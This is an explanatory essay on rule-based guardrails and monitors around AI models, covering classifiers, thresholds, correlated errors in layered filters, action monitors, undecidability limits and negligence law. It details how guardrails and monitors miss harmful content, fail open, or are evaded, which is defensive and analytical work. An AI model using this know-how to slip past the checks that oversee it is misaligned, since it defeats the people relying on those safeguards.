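# Rule-based guardrails on machine-learning systems: how they fail, and how they count as evidence of reasonable care

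## What is a rule-based guardrail, and what does the law mean by reasonable care?

A guardrail is a check outside a machine-learning model that inspects the model's inputs, its outputs, or the actions that a system running on it is about to take. It can block what it inspects, change it, or flag it by recording that it found something. A guardrail is rule-based when its decision follows from conditions someone has written down, such as a banned phrase, a required format or a forbidden action. Companies that offer chatbots and other AI systems use guardrails to enforce a policy, which is the set of outputs and actions they want to forbid.

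AI developers also cite these checks in court. In Raine v. OpenAI, a California suit over a teenager's suicide, the maker of ChatGPT answered in November 2025 that it "took reasonable steps, including building safety guardrails into its models". Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes this passage as typical of how AI developers defend themselves. "Reasonable" is a legal term here. Negligence is civil liability for harm that follows from a failure to take reasonable care, meaning the precautions a reasonably prudent person or company would take in the same circumstances.

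### Why the checks sit outside the model

A model is a mathematical function that maps inputs to outputs, such as y = 3x + 1. In ordinary software, programmers write the function themselves, so when the program goes wrong, someone can look for the responsible line and change it. A modern language model consists of a vast number of numerical values, called weights, that nobody chose individually. As Ramakrishnan explains, they start out more or less random. A learning algorithm gives the model the first five words of "The cat sat on a mat", compares its prediction with the actual last word, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this over much of the text on the internet.

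Engineers call the resulting model opaque because even the company that trained it, which can read every weight, generally cannot identify the ones that produce bad advice about medicines. Interpretability researchers are working on this, but developers cannot yet reliably remove an unwanted behaviour the way a programmer deletes a line of code.

Developers can give the model safety training or put checks around it. In one kind of safety training, the model trains on examples of good answers written by people. In another, a separate model learns from human judgments how to score answers, and further training adjusts the weights towards answers that score well. Both methods change the model itself so that it tends to behave better. A guardrail leaves the weights unchanged, which is part of the definition in *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against deliberate evasion.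 The practical advantage is that a company can update a guardrail without touching the model, according to *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* (2025), a study by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *ADMITBench* (2026) draws a design argument from several systems for controlling AI agents, which is that the component that generates an answer should be separate from the one trusted to approve it.

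Users may find it hard to tell a guardrail from safety training, because a guardrail that blocks an answer usually replaces it with a stock refusal, and a safety-trained model declines a request in almost the same words. Lawyers also blur the distinction. OpenAI's phrase about guardrails built "into its models" describes, on its face, what engineers would call safety training.

The difference matters most when a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. The guardrails stay on the company's servers, and Ramakrishnan notes that a person with modest technical skill can also train away the model's built-in safeguards.

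### From word lists to judges

The simplest guardrail is a list of banned words. A slightly more capable version uses regular expressions, which are patterns that describe the form of a piece of text. Wang and colleagues mention a detector that finds phone numbers and email addresses this way. A format check specifies what an acceptable output looks like and rejects everything else. If a booking assistant may return only a date and a clinic code, a paragraph of medical advice fails the check whatever its content. These guardrails are fully rule-based, because anyone can read the rule, run it again on the same text and get the same result. As Wang and colleagues observe, they are weak against wording that the rule's writer did not foresee.

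Scripted dialogue rules govern a conversation as it unfolds. With NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from the chip maker Nvidia, a developer uses a dedicated language to specify which checks run before and after the model's turn and what happens when one is triggered. These scripts are not always purely rule-based. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a system for intercepting the actions of AI agents, points out that the condition in such a script can be a keyword or another model's verdict on the text.

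A classifier is a smaller trained model that gives a text a score for belonging to a harmful category, and the guardrail acts when the score passes a threshold. The experiments in *MAS-Guard* (2026) used LlamaFirewall, a security toolkit that combines several detectors. A classifier blocked text at a threshold of 0.9, a language model checked the agent's behaviour, and a set of regular expressions looked for unsafe code. The set-up let material through whenever a scanner returned an error. A person chose both that rule and the 0.9 threshold, but the score itself comes from weights that are opaque in the same way as those of the model being guarded.

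A second language model can also judge an agent's answers. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), people write one list of what the answers may do and another of what they may not do, and the model decides whether a particular answer falls under either. One forbidden item is claiming abilities the agent does not have, which no word list could catch. But nobody can tell from reading the lists how the model will treat a borderline answer.

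Rules on actions apply to agents, which are AI systems that run commands, send messages or make purchases. An action monitor checks each step an agent tries to take and can stop it beforehand. *ADMITBench* describes AgentSpec, a language for writing these rules, in which each rule has a trigger, a predicate (a condition to test) and an enforcement step. For example, a rule might be triggered by an attempt to delete files, test whether they lie outside the project folder, and halt the deletion if they do. *AgentTrust* treats actions separately because a content classifier's verdict on a disk-wiping command depends on the surrounding text, when what matters is that the deletion can't be undone. Because a command has a definite form, a rule on actions can be as plain as a word list. There are also hybrids, such as GuardAgent, which uses a language model to turn a request in ordinary English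 into checking code. The model writes the rule and the code applies it, the reverse of the arrangement in *Persona Guardrail*.

"Rule-based" therefore has a narrow sense and a wide one. Wang and colleagues use the narrow sense, which covers keywords, patterns and similar heuristics, and put classifiers and language-model judges in separate categories. The wide sense also covers a classifier with a fixed threshold, since its last step follows from a written condition. Neither sense covers a language-model judge, even one that works from a written policy. Specialists disagree on some cases. For example, *guardscope* (2026) lists Llama Guard, a screening model from Meta, among the classifiers, while Wang and colleagues put it with the language-model guardrails. The distinction matters in litigation because a company can show exactly why a word list let a message through. With a classifier, it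 can show the score and the threshold but may be unable to explain much about why the score was low.

Every kind of guardrail makes two sorts of error. Suppose a company bans the word "kill". If a programmer asks what a "kill switch" is, the guardrail blocks a permitted question, which is called a false alarm, or false positive. A question about how to poison a neighbour gets answered if it doesn't contain the banned word, and this is a miss, or false negative. Unit 42 included harmless questions like the one about the kill switch in its tests to see whether commercial guardrails could distinguish them from real threats. Relaxing a rule usually reduces false alarms but increases misses, so whoever sets the rule has to decide how much of each to accept, and a court may later examine that decision.

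### The four elements of negligence

A tort is an act or omission that causes harm for which the law offers a remedy, usually money. Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, developed mainly by judges rather than legislatures. Ramakrishnan considers ordinary negligence the only form of tort liability that currently clearly applies to AI developers.

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) illustrates negligence with a motorist who causes a fatal collision while looking at a phone. The plaintiff must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty, the defendant breached it, the breach caused the injury, and the injury is of a kind the law recognises. The standard of proof is the preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. Canadian courts usually use the same four elements. According to UBC Wiki, some scholars would split causation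 into two questions, whether the breach in fact caused the harm and whether the link is close enough to justify liability.

A negligence claim fails if the defendant owed no duty of care. In September 2026, Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported that the company had asked a Florida federal court to throw out a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no legal duty to warn anyone. If the judge agrees that there was no duty, that claim fails regardless of how good ChatGPT's guardrails were. Duty is also narrow where the harm is purely financial or emotional. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer's carelessness leads an AI sales agent to defraud a customer, who has no negligence claim against the developer under existing doctrine.

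Guardrails matter mainly to the question of breach. California's standard instruction tells jurors to decide how "a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation. If a guardrail missed something, jurors would still need to consider whether a careful company would have had that kind of guardrail, where it would have set the threshold, and whether its staff would have looked at the flags. Courts have several tests for such questions but no single federal standard for AI. Elizabeth Och, in *Negligence & AI*, a commentary from the law firm Hogan Lovells, expects courts to piece together a standard from industry practice, expert testimony and companies' own policies.

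Causation requires that the breach itself caused the injury. Suppose a company carelessly ran its chatbot without a self-harm filter, but the evidence shows that every filter then available would have missed the messages in question. In principle, the company's carelessness did not cause the harm. Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for AI developers, argues that plaintiffs will find this link very hard to prove because models are opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the requirement in other fields. When a careless act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, some judges let the jury infer that the act caused it. Strong evidence of bad safeguards can therefore help a plaintiff prove causation as well as breach.

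### How a design defect differs

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) describes the question in product liability as whether "harm was caused by a defective product", whereas an ordinary tort case depends on whether someone acted carelessly. A design is defective if its foreseeable risks could reasonably have been lower, or if it is less safe than consumers expect; states differ on which test they use. Under one California jury instruction, the plaintiff must prove that the product's design was a substantial factor in the harm. The defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, and the jury considers, among other things, whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. That safer design can be one that includes a guardrail the company left out.

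Courts have not settled whether an AI system is a "product", since they have traditionally treated software as a service or as a vehicle for ideas. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a suit over a chatbot's conversations with an underage user, a federal district court in Florida held in 2025 that the chatbot was a product so far as the claims arose from defects such as missing age verification and reporting mechanisms. It dismissed the parts of the product claim that rested on what the chatbot had expressed. The surviving parts concern features that are closer to the checks around a model than to the model's output.

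Lawyers disagree about which theory will dominate. The law firm K&L Gates, in its alert *AI Product Liability* (2026), expects product liability to be one of the main theories in the coming litigation, and cites the European Union's revised directive on defective products and American state laws. Ramakrishnan thinks product liability is a poor fit, and his example is a guardrail in which software flags suspicious use and employees review the flags. How much human review is reasonable depends on how good the software is. A negligence claim lets a jury weigh the two together, while a design claim isolates the software. A monitoring model that runs separately inside the company and was never sold may also not be part of any product. Catherine Sharkey, the leading academic defender of product liability for AI, answers that plaintiffs can cite a developer's choices about data and testing in a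 design claim too. In practice plaintiffs plead both theories, and the two can become the same question. In 1998 a California appeal court held that a jury could not find General Motors negligent in designing a vehicle whose design was not defective.

### Three stages of a lawsuit

A court may look at these questions at three points, and it does something different at each.

Soon after the plaintiff files, the defendant can move to dismiss. The judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. Nobody has yet produced evidence about thresholds, test results or flags, and the arguments are often purely legal. In Garcia, for example, the first ground in Character Technologies' motion was that the First Amendment bars liability of this kind, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a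 set of teaching slides. The judge in Garcia let much of the case go forward, which meant that the allegations, if true, could support a claim. That ruling did not decide whether the company had been careful, and a dismissal on free-speech grounds would not have decided it either. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided that question.

If a case survives, the parties exchange documents and question witnesses under oath, a phase called discovery. Either side may then ask for summary judgment. The judge looks at the evidence and ends the case without a trial if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. Summary judgment is normally the first point at which a company's records of its guardrails can count as evidence.

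At trial the jury, or a judge sitting without one, decides what happened and whether the defendant took reasonable care. Juries usually return a general verdict, which names the winning side without giving reasons or separating breach from causation. If a company wins, the jury may have found its guardrails adequate, or it may have found them poor but not thought that they caused the harm.

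## How does a guardrail decide what to block?

Most commercial systems have several guardrails around one model, and each message passes through them in order. Suppose a customer writes to an online pharmacy's chatbot, which can answer questions and place orders: "My dog ate two of my sleeping tablets. Will they kill him? Also, please send a repeat order to 14 Mill Lane." The message is harmless, but it contains a violent word, a drug, a personal address and a request for action, so almost every check has something to examine.

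### From the customer's message to the log

Nvidia's *Guardrail Types* sorts the checks in NeMo Guardrails, which it calls rails, by what they apply to. Rails can apply to the user's input, documents the system looks up, the course of the conversation, tool calls or the model's output. A tool call is the model's request that other software do something, such as place an order. Input and output rails are the most common.

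The text usually needs cleaning first. Software converts different encodings of the same letter into one standard form, so that later checks treat them as the same letter. It may also hide personal data. *guardscope* mentions Presidio, a tool that detects and redacts sensitive content. Here, Presidio could replace the address with a placeholder, and the ordering software would restore the address later.

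The next step is pattern matching. Nvidia's *Release Notes* list a regular-expression detector among the additions to NeMo Guardrails, and the three cloud platforms that Unit 42 tested let customers write their own blocklists. A pharmacy that blocked the word "kill" would turn away this dog owner, so its list might include only the format of a bank card number and a few phrases that no honest customer has reason to type.

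A classifier then scores what is left. The AI company Reflection released one of the newest, Iris Content Guard, in November 2026. The model reads a message once, writes no text, and returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, *Iris Content Guard*, 2026). By default it flags the message if any score reaches 0.5. Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe.

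Other guard models take the written policy as input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that an ordinary classifier learns the policy only indirectly, from examples people labelled under it, so it has to be retrained when the policy changes. A developer using gpt-oss-safeguard supplies the policy along with the message and can change it by editing the text. In March 2026 OpenAI added ready-made policies for teenage users, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026), a guard model released in June, also accepts custom policies. Granite Guardian 4.1, which IBM (2026) released in April, scored 0.84 at judging whether a text meets several written instructions at once, compared with 0.46 for version 3.3, but did slightly worse on general safety tests.

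A reasoning model needs time and computing power to read a policy, and OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate. In areas such as biology and self-harm, the company therefore runs small, fast classifiers on everything and passes only the relevant material to a reasoning model. In some recent launches, safety reasoning accounted for up to 16% of the computing power used.

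These reasoning models also write out an explanation, which looks like useful evidence for a company that later has to justify a decision. OpenAI tells developers that they can read it to understand how the model reached its verdict. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) made a different reasoning guard produce its explanations again, and only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed. Verdicts with longer explanations were no more likely to be correct. Na infers that the explanation may largely come after the decision. Stable verdicts don't prove that, since sound reasoning would also keep reaching the same answer, but a written explanation isn't reliable proof of why a guardrail acted.

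Suppose the pharmacy's classifier gives the dog message 0.62 for self-harm and the threshold is 0.7. The message goes through, and the model starts telling the customer to ring a vet. Chatbots usually display an answer as the model produces it, so a check that waits for the full text comes too late. One version of Qwen3Guard scores the reply token by token (a token is a word or part of one). Na's own guard runs again after every sentence and stops the reply when the score reaches the threshold.

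Each check adds delay. In the default set-up of NeMo Guardrails, a language model does the checking, so a message that passes needs three model calls in sequence to check the input, generate the answer and check the output. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) measured about 10 to 15 seconds for messages that passed and half a second for those the input check blocked. To avoid this delay, OpenAI sometimes runs its reasoning model's checks in the background while the user reads the answer. The company can still intervene, but the user may already have seen the harmful part.

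The model now sends the ordering software a request for more tablets. A rule on tool calls can check the drug, quantity and address, and hold the order for a pharmacist if the address is new. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a way to submit the contents of a tool call for checking without generating a reply from the model. The AgentTrust system has 174 rules for agents' actions, and each can allow, warn, block or send the action to a person for review, which protects people only if a reviewer is on duty. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested those rules alongside language-model judges and found that five conclusions changed depending on whether "review" counted as stopping the action.

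Finally, the system writes a log. According to Nvidia's *Release Notes* for version 0.24 of NeMo Guardrails, the log can show which rails ran, which models they called and how long they took. The developer must choose what happens when a check crashes. A system that fails open lets the message through, and one that fails closed blocks it. Version 0.24 fixed a fault in the software's checking service, which could return a pass when the requested check could not run. A record from an earlier version might therefore show a pass for a message that no guardrail had inspected.

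Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) note in *CorrectGuard* that privacy promises often prevent staff from reading customers' messages. In those cases, even an accurate log shows the operator what the guardrail decided but not whether it was right.

### What moving the threshold trades away

If the pharmacy lowers its threshold from 0.7 to 0.5, the chatbot refuses to help the dog owner. If it keeps 0.7, a message from someone in real danger that scores 0.55 also gets through. No threshold can block that message and still allow the dog owner's, because the classifier gave the dog owner's message the higher score.

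*ConformalGuard* (2026) scores a fresh sample of legitimate messages and sets the threshold so that only a small, fixed share of them exceed it. With the language model Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, this reduced false alarms from 4.0% to 0.8% of legitimate messages, but the share of harmful messages caught fell by 6.3 percentage points. On a service that handles 999,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 harmful ones a day, those rates would mean about 32,000 fewer false alarms and 63 more misses each day. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 63 missed messages could cause.

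The method works only if future messages resemble the sample, so the developer has to repeat it after any change to the model or its instructions. Ovalle and colleagues call their default threshold of 0.5 a starting point and tell users to choose thresholds using their own labelled conversations. A company that keeps the default is using a trade-off that someone else chose, and it probably doesn't know the false-alarm rate for its own customers.

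Some guard models give the developer little to adjust. Ovalle and colleagues compared classifiers by F1, a score that combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flagged items that are harmful. On users' requests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose language model, scored 88.5% and Iris Content Guard scored 88.8%. When the researchers set each model's threshold to flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris Content Guard caught 78.6% of harmful requests, while DeepSeek caught 46.6%. Reasoning models tend to give scores very close to 0 or 1. When many safe and harmful messages all score nearly 1, a threshold high enough to avoid flagging the safe ones also misses the harmful ones.

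The best setting also depends on whose policy the guardrail has to enforce. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which treats "controversial" text as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe. To find controversial examples, Alibaba's researchers trained some models to lean towards flagging and others to lean towards passing, then collected the texts on which they disagreed. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the largest version scores an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on Aegis, a public set of test messages. On a test set from OpenAI, it scores higher in loose mode, with 81.3 against 68.8 in strict mode, because the people who labelled the two sets had different standards for what counts as unsafe.

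The names of filter settings can mislead. Unit 42 found that cloud platforms commonly label their strictest setting "Low", meaning a low tolerance for risk. A lawyer who reads in a company's records that the self-harm filter was on "Low" could easily conclude that the filter was lenient.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter blocks 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It catches 950 harmful messages and misses 50, but it also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless messages. Only about 9% of the 10,940 messages it blocks are harmful.

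This looks odd for a filter that is 95% or 99% accurate, depending on which figure one quotes. The reason is that harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so a small error rate on the large group produces more alarms than a high success rate on the small one. If p is the share of messages that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

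cp / (cp + f(1 − p)).

The share of interactions that are attacks, p, matters as much as the quality of the filter. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of ordinary interactions. If one interaction in a hundred is an attack, 47.6% of the interactions it interrupts are attacks. If only one in a thousand is an attack, the false-alarm rate must be ten times lower to keep that percentage about the same.

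Detectors show the same effect in tests. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined software meant to detect when an outsider has taken control of an AI agent. One detector ranked a random attack above a random harmless case 88% of the time, but when attacks made up 2% of cases, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. About 12% of its alerts were right when all the harmless cases were ordinary, and about 4% when all of them resembled attacks. A company that quotes such a figure needs to say what its harmless test cases looked like.

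In the million-message example, a flag raises the chance that a message is harmful from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 12. But when a plaintiff shows that a company's filter flagged a user, the flag alone doesn't mean that the company knew the user was dangerous. Somebody would have had to read the message, and reading all 10,940 flagged messages at two minutes each would take about 46 people a full eight-hour day.

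Checking fewer things can reduce the load. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests concentrating on high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of the traffic. The pharmacy could send only flagged orders for sedatives to a pharmacist and skip questions about dogs.

### Adding another filter

The service could also add a second filter that has the same error rates and can block a message on its own. If the two filters make their errors independently, the second catches 95% of the 50 harmful messages that the first misses, leaving an average of 2.5 a day. False alarms roughly double, because the second filter blocks 1% of the harmless messages that the first allows.

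But if B catches only 40% of what A missed, 30 harmful messages get through instead of 2.5. Testing B alone wouldn't reveal this problem, because B would still catch 95% of all harmful messages.

The company could instead require both filters to agree before blocking anything. That removes almost all the false alarms but increases the misses.

| Arrangement | Harmful messages missed per day | False alarms per day |
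|---|---|---|
| A alone | 50 | 9,990 |
| Either can block, independent errors | 2.5 | about 19,880 |
| Either can block, B catches 40% of A's misses | 30 | up to about 19,880 |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 97.5 | about 100 |

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two filters that see the same input. If p₁ and p₂ are their miss rates, the share of harmful messages that both miss is

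p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Independent errors have a ρ of zero, which leaves only the product p₁p₂. In the example both miss rates are 0.05, and 30 joint misses in 1,000 correspond to a ρ of about 0.58.

Correlations of that size occur in practice. Yang ran AgentTrust's rules and four language-model judges on 1,119 possible actions by AI agents, 560 of which should have been blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of those 560. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. The written rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but combined with one of the judges they missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. Using judges from different companies made little difference.

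Yang also shows that a filter's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to other checks. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by 20% but caught none of the bad actions that a panel of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the bad actions but, for each panel, stopped two or three that the panel had missed.

These results don't mean that adding a word list is enough. The developers had used two of Yang's three sets of test cases to improve the rules. On the third, which covered unfamiliar cases, the rules missed 52.9% of the 87 bad actions, and 87 is too few to establish that rules and judges fail independently there. Yang also didn't test against an attacker searching for an action that would get past both the rules and the judges.

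Filters trained on similar data share errors. If a slang term for a drug is missing from the training examples, every classifier that learned from them is likely to miss it, and mistakes in the labels spread the same way. Developers often use the same public collections. Iris Content Guard, for example, learned partly from WildGuardMix, WildChat and Aegis. Na trained a fast guard on the 123,093 examples that another team had used for a slow, reasoning one, so two products that work differently can have the same gaps. Language models also do much of the labelling. Several Qwen models voted on labels for Qwen3Guard, and a jury of language models labelled examples for Iris Content Guard. That jury agreed with the majority of human labellers on 88% of requests and 83% of responses, and a classifier trained on its labels can reproduce the disagreements.

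Training data can't explain all of the overlap, because some messages are hard to classify. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which separate programmers wrote software to the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. Yang tried to measure how much of the judges' overlap came from difficulty alone and got answers between 32% and 62%, depending on the method. Nobody can yet reliably predict how much of the overlap a company would remove by training its second filter on different data. But the company can measure the overlap by running both filters on the same labelled messages and counting the ones that both miss.

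### Fixed limits on a car

Guardrails are also used on systems that move. Suppose a learned model controls a car's steering and speed, and engineers add a fixed rule that the car must always be able to stop before it reaches an obstacle. Two simple programs enforce the rule. A monitor checks each of the model's commands against it, and a fallback controller can do little except brake. Engineers call this a Simplex architecture.

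Every tenth of a second, the monitor calculates where the model's next command would leave the car, and allows the command only if the car could still stop before hitting anything ahead. The stopping distance is speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking rate). At 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour, a car whose brakes take half a second to respond travels 10 metres before it starts to slow. If it then slows by 6 metres per second every second, it needs another 33.3 metres, for a total of 43.3. Suppose a stationary lorry is 50 metres ahead and the model's command is to hold the same speed. A tenth of a second later the lorry would be 48 metres away, so the monitor allows the command. When the lorry is 45 metres away, the same command would leave only 43 metres, so the monitor rejects it and switches control to the fallback, which brakes immediately and stops the car 1.7 metres from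 the lorry. The monitor can return control to the model once the road is clear.

The monitor has to hand control to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent a crash. If it waited until the car was about to hit the lorry, it would detect the danger correctly but too late. Because it has to act early, it sometimes brakes when the learned model would have stopped in time anyway. Those interventions are false alarms, and a larger safety margin produces more of them.

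The fallback is simple so that engineers can prove mathematically that it stops the car in time from any position in which the monitor might hand over control. They don't have to prove anything about the learned model, because its commands reach the wheels only if the monitor approves them. But the proof holds only if its assumptions are true. On a wet road that halves the braking rate, the car needs 76.7 metres to stop, and a monitor still using the dry-road figure would hand over too late. The monitor would also fail if the sensors didn't detect the lorry.

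*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) contrasts such methods with guardrail toolkits for text, which typically check individual inputs and outputs rather than enforce a condition over a long sequence of steps. Enforcing such a condition on a conversation is difficult partly because harm, unlike speed or distance, is not measurable there. The pharmacy has no equivalent of a stopping distance, so it can't calculate how much further a conversation can go before an intervention comes too late.

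## Could any set of rules be complete?

A company can reduce its guardrails' errors by adding filters and adjusting thresholds, but for some policies no guardrail can avoid all errors. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved which policies these are. Whether a policy is one of them depends on what it forbids, however well the guardrail is engineered. The proof assumes an idealised model that can produce any text of any length.

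### The theorem and its proof

Amer and colleagues treat a language model as a program that takes a prompt and a random seed and produces a finite string of characters. The seed represents the random choices that let a model answer the same question differently. They call a model "full" if every possible string is its output for some prompt and seed. A policy is a set of forbidden strings, and a guardrail is a program that reads the prompt and the output and always finishes with a verdict.

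A guardrail is sound if it has no misses, permissive if it has no false alarms, and exact if it has neither. It is easy to make a guardrail sound by blocking everything, or permissive by passing everything, but hard to make it exact.

A policy is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine, for any string, whether the policy forbids it. The algorithm can take a very long time, but it must always finish. The theorem is that, for a full model, an exact guardrail exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

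Half of the proof is easy. If an algorithm can decide whether any given output violates the policy, the guardrail can run that algorithm on each output and block the ones that do.

For the other half, suppose someone has an exact guardrail and wants to know whether the policy forbids a string w. The guardrail takes both a prompt and an output, so they first need a prompt that leads to w. To find one, they can run the model on every pair of prompt and seed, in a fixed order, until a pair produces w. The search always ends, because a full model produces every string eventually. They then run the guardrail on that prompt and w to learn whether the policy forbids w. This works for any string, so the search and the guardrail together are an algorithm that decides the policy. If no such algorithm exists, there can't be an exact guardrail.

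A guardrail for an undecidable policy also makes infinitely many errors. Suppose it were wrong about only 500 strings. An engineer could add a table with the right answers for those 500, and the corrected guardrail would decide the policy, which is impossible. The same argument works for any finite number. A sound guardrail for such a policy therefore blocks infinitely many permitted outputs, and a permissive one passes infinitely many forbidden outputs. Using a second language model as the judge doesn't help, since that is also a program. A guardrail that makes random choices is still wrong at least half the time on at least one output.

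The theorem would apply to nothing if every policy were decidable, but Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose a perfect predictor existed. A programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code and then does the opposite, looping forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if the prediction is "runs forever". The prediction would be wrong in both cases, so a perfect predictor cannot exist.

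### Which policies an algorithm can decide

Whether a text contains a phrase from a banned list is decidable, because software can check for every phrase in a single pass. Such a rule can take some account of context, for example by banning a word unless a particular second word follows it. If the online pharmacy's policy is that its chatbot must never output the words "guaranteed cure", a simple filter can enforce it exactly. But a sentence that promises a cure in other words would get through without violating the policy, even though the pharmacy would presumably want to stop it.

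Policies about truth are harder. Amer and colleagues use arithmetic as their test because "true" has a clear meaning there. A theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 implies that no program can list all the true sentences of arithmetic without also listing false ones. An exact guardrail against false arithmetic would make such a list possible, since a program could go through every sentence and keep those that the guardrail passed. So no exact guardrail exists for that policy. Narrower policies about truth can be decidable. For example, an algorithm can settle every arithmetic sentence that involves only addition. Likewise, the pharmacy can check a dose exactly against its own product list if the chatbot has to state doses in a fixed format.

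Chatbots also write programs, and a company may want to forbid programs that do something harmful when they run. A program might, for example, carry out a long calculation and delete the customer's files only if the calculation finishes. To classify it correctly from its code, a guardrail would have to determine whether the calculation ever finishes, and Turing showed that no algorithm can do this in every case. Rice's theorem extends this result to every policy that is based only on programs' behaviour and that forbids some programs and permits others.

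Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless only if no such number exists. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. All of the code is visible and easy to read. Running the program would prove it unsafe if the safe opened, but even a million steps without that happening would not prove it safe.

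A guardrail can still avoid misses by accepting false alarms. The eBPF verifier, which checks extensions to an operating system's kernel, admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. Adding rules to such a verifier reduces the number of safe programs it rejects but can't bring it to zero. For any rulebook that certifies only safe programs, Pérez-Acle shows how to write a safe program that the rulebook can't certify. The program searches for its own certificate and, if it finds one, opens the safe, which would make the program unsafe. A rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program therefore can't issue that certificate, so the search never ends and the safe stays shut. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's own checking software, and anyone who improves the rulebook can write a new program of this kind in the same way.

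False alarms can also do harm. Amer and colleagues point out that a blocked answer may have contained a warning or a remedy that somebody needed.

The policies at issue in lawsuits over chatbots usually concern a message's effect on its reader. Amer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide which messages would lead a certain idealised reader to do harm. That reader carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. People don't behave like this, and they say explicitly that their result "is not a theorem about persuasion", so it doesn't prove that a perfect self-harm filter is impossible. Someone would first have to specify which messages "never encourage self-harm" forbids, and whether the rule is decidable may depend on how they do so.

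### Why an action monitor can be exact

A guardrail that reads a program's code has to predict what the program will do, whereas an action monitor can wait until the program tries something forbidden. The monitor can let the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture check numbers indefinitely and stop it only if it tries to open the safe. This requires no knowledge of prime numbers. The monitor prevents every forbidden action and never stops a program that would not have attempted one.

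A similar condition applies to monitors as to text. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether a given sequence of actions has broken the policy. When the policy is a list of forbidden actions, the algorithm looks up each action in the list. This works only if engineers have specified the harmful actions precisely and the monitor observes every action and can stop it before it takes effect.

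Those assumptions fail when the harm lies in the content of an action. The pharmacy's monitor can detect that the chatbot is about to send a message, but the chatbot sends messages all day. To identify a forbidden message, the monitor has to classify the text, so it has the same limits as any other text filter. Similarly, a harmful program may do nothing more unusual than write a file. If another program later runs that file, a monitor on the second program can still stop the harmful step.

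Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes an assistant that sends email and makes payments. One policy limits the total it may transfer to any one recipient in a day. A monitor can enforce this exactly by keeping a running total for each recipient. It can also enforce a rule that the assistant must send nothing after the user withdraws permission, because it only has to remember whether permission has been withdrawn. A third policy forbids emailing personal data to anyone not on an approved list. Checking the list is easy, but a classifier or some other fallible judge has to decide whether an email "contains personal data", so the rule as a whole is no more reliable than that judge.

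No such monitor can enforce certain rules about actions. Ray considers the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The monitor has to allow or block the payment before the confirmation is sent. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the payment can't be undone. If it blocks the payment, it may stop an assistant that would have sent the confirmation a moment later.

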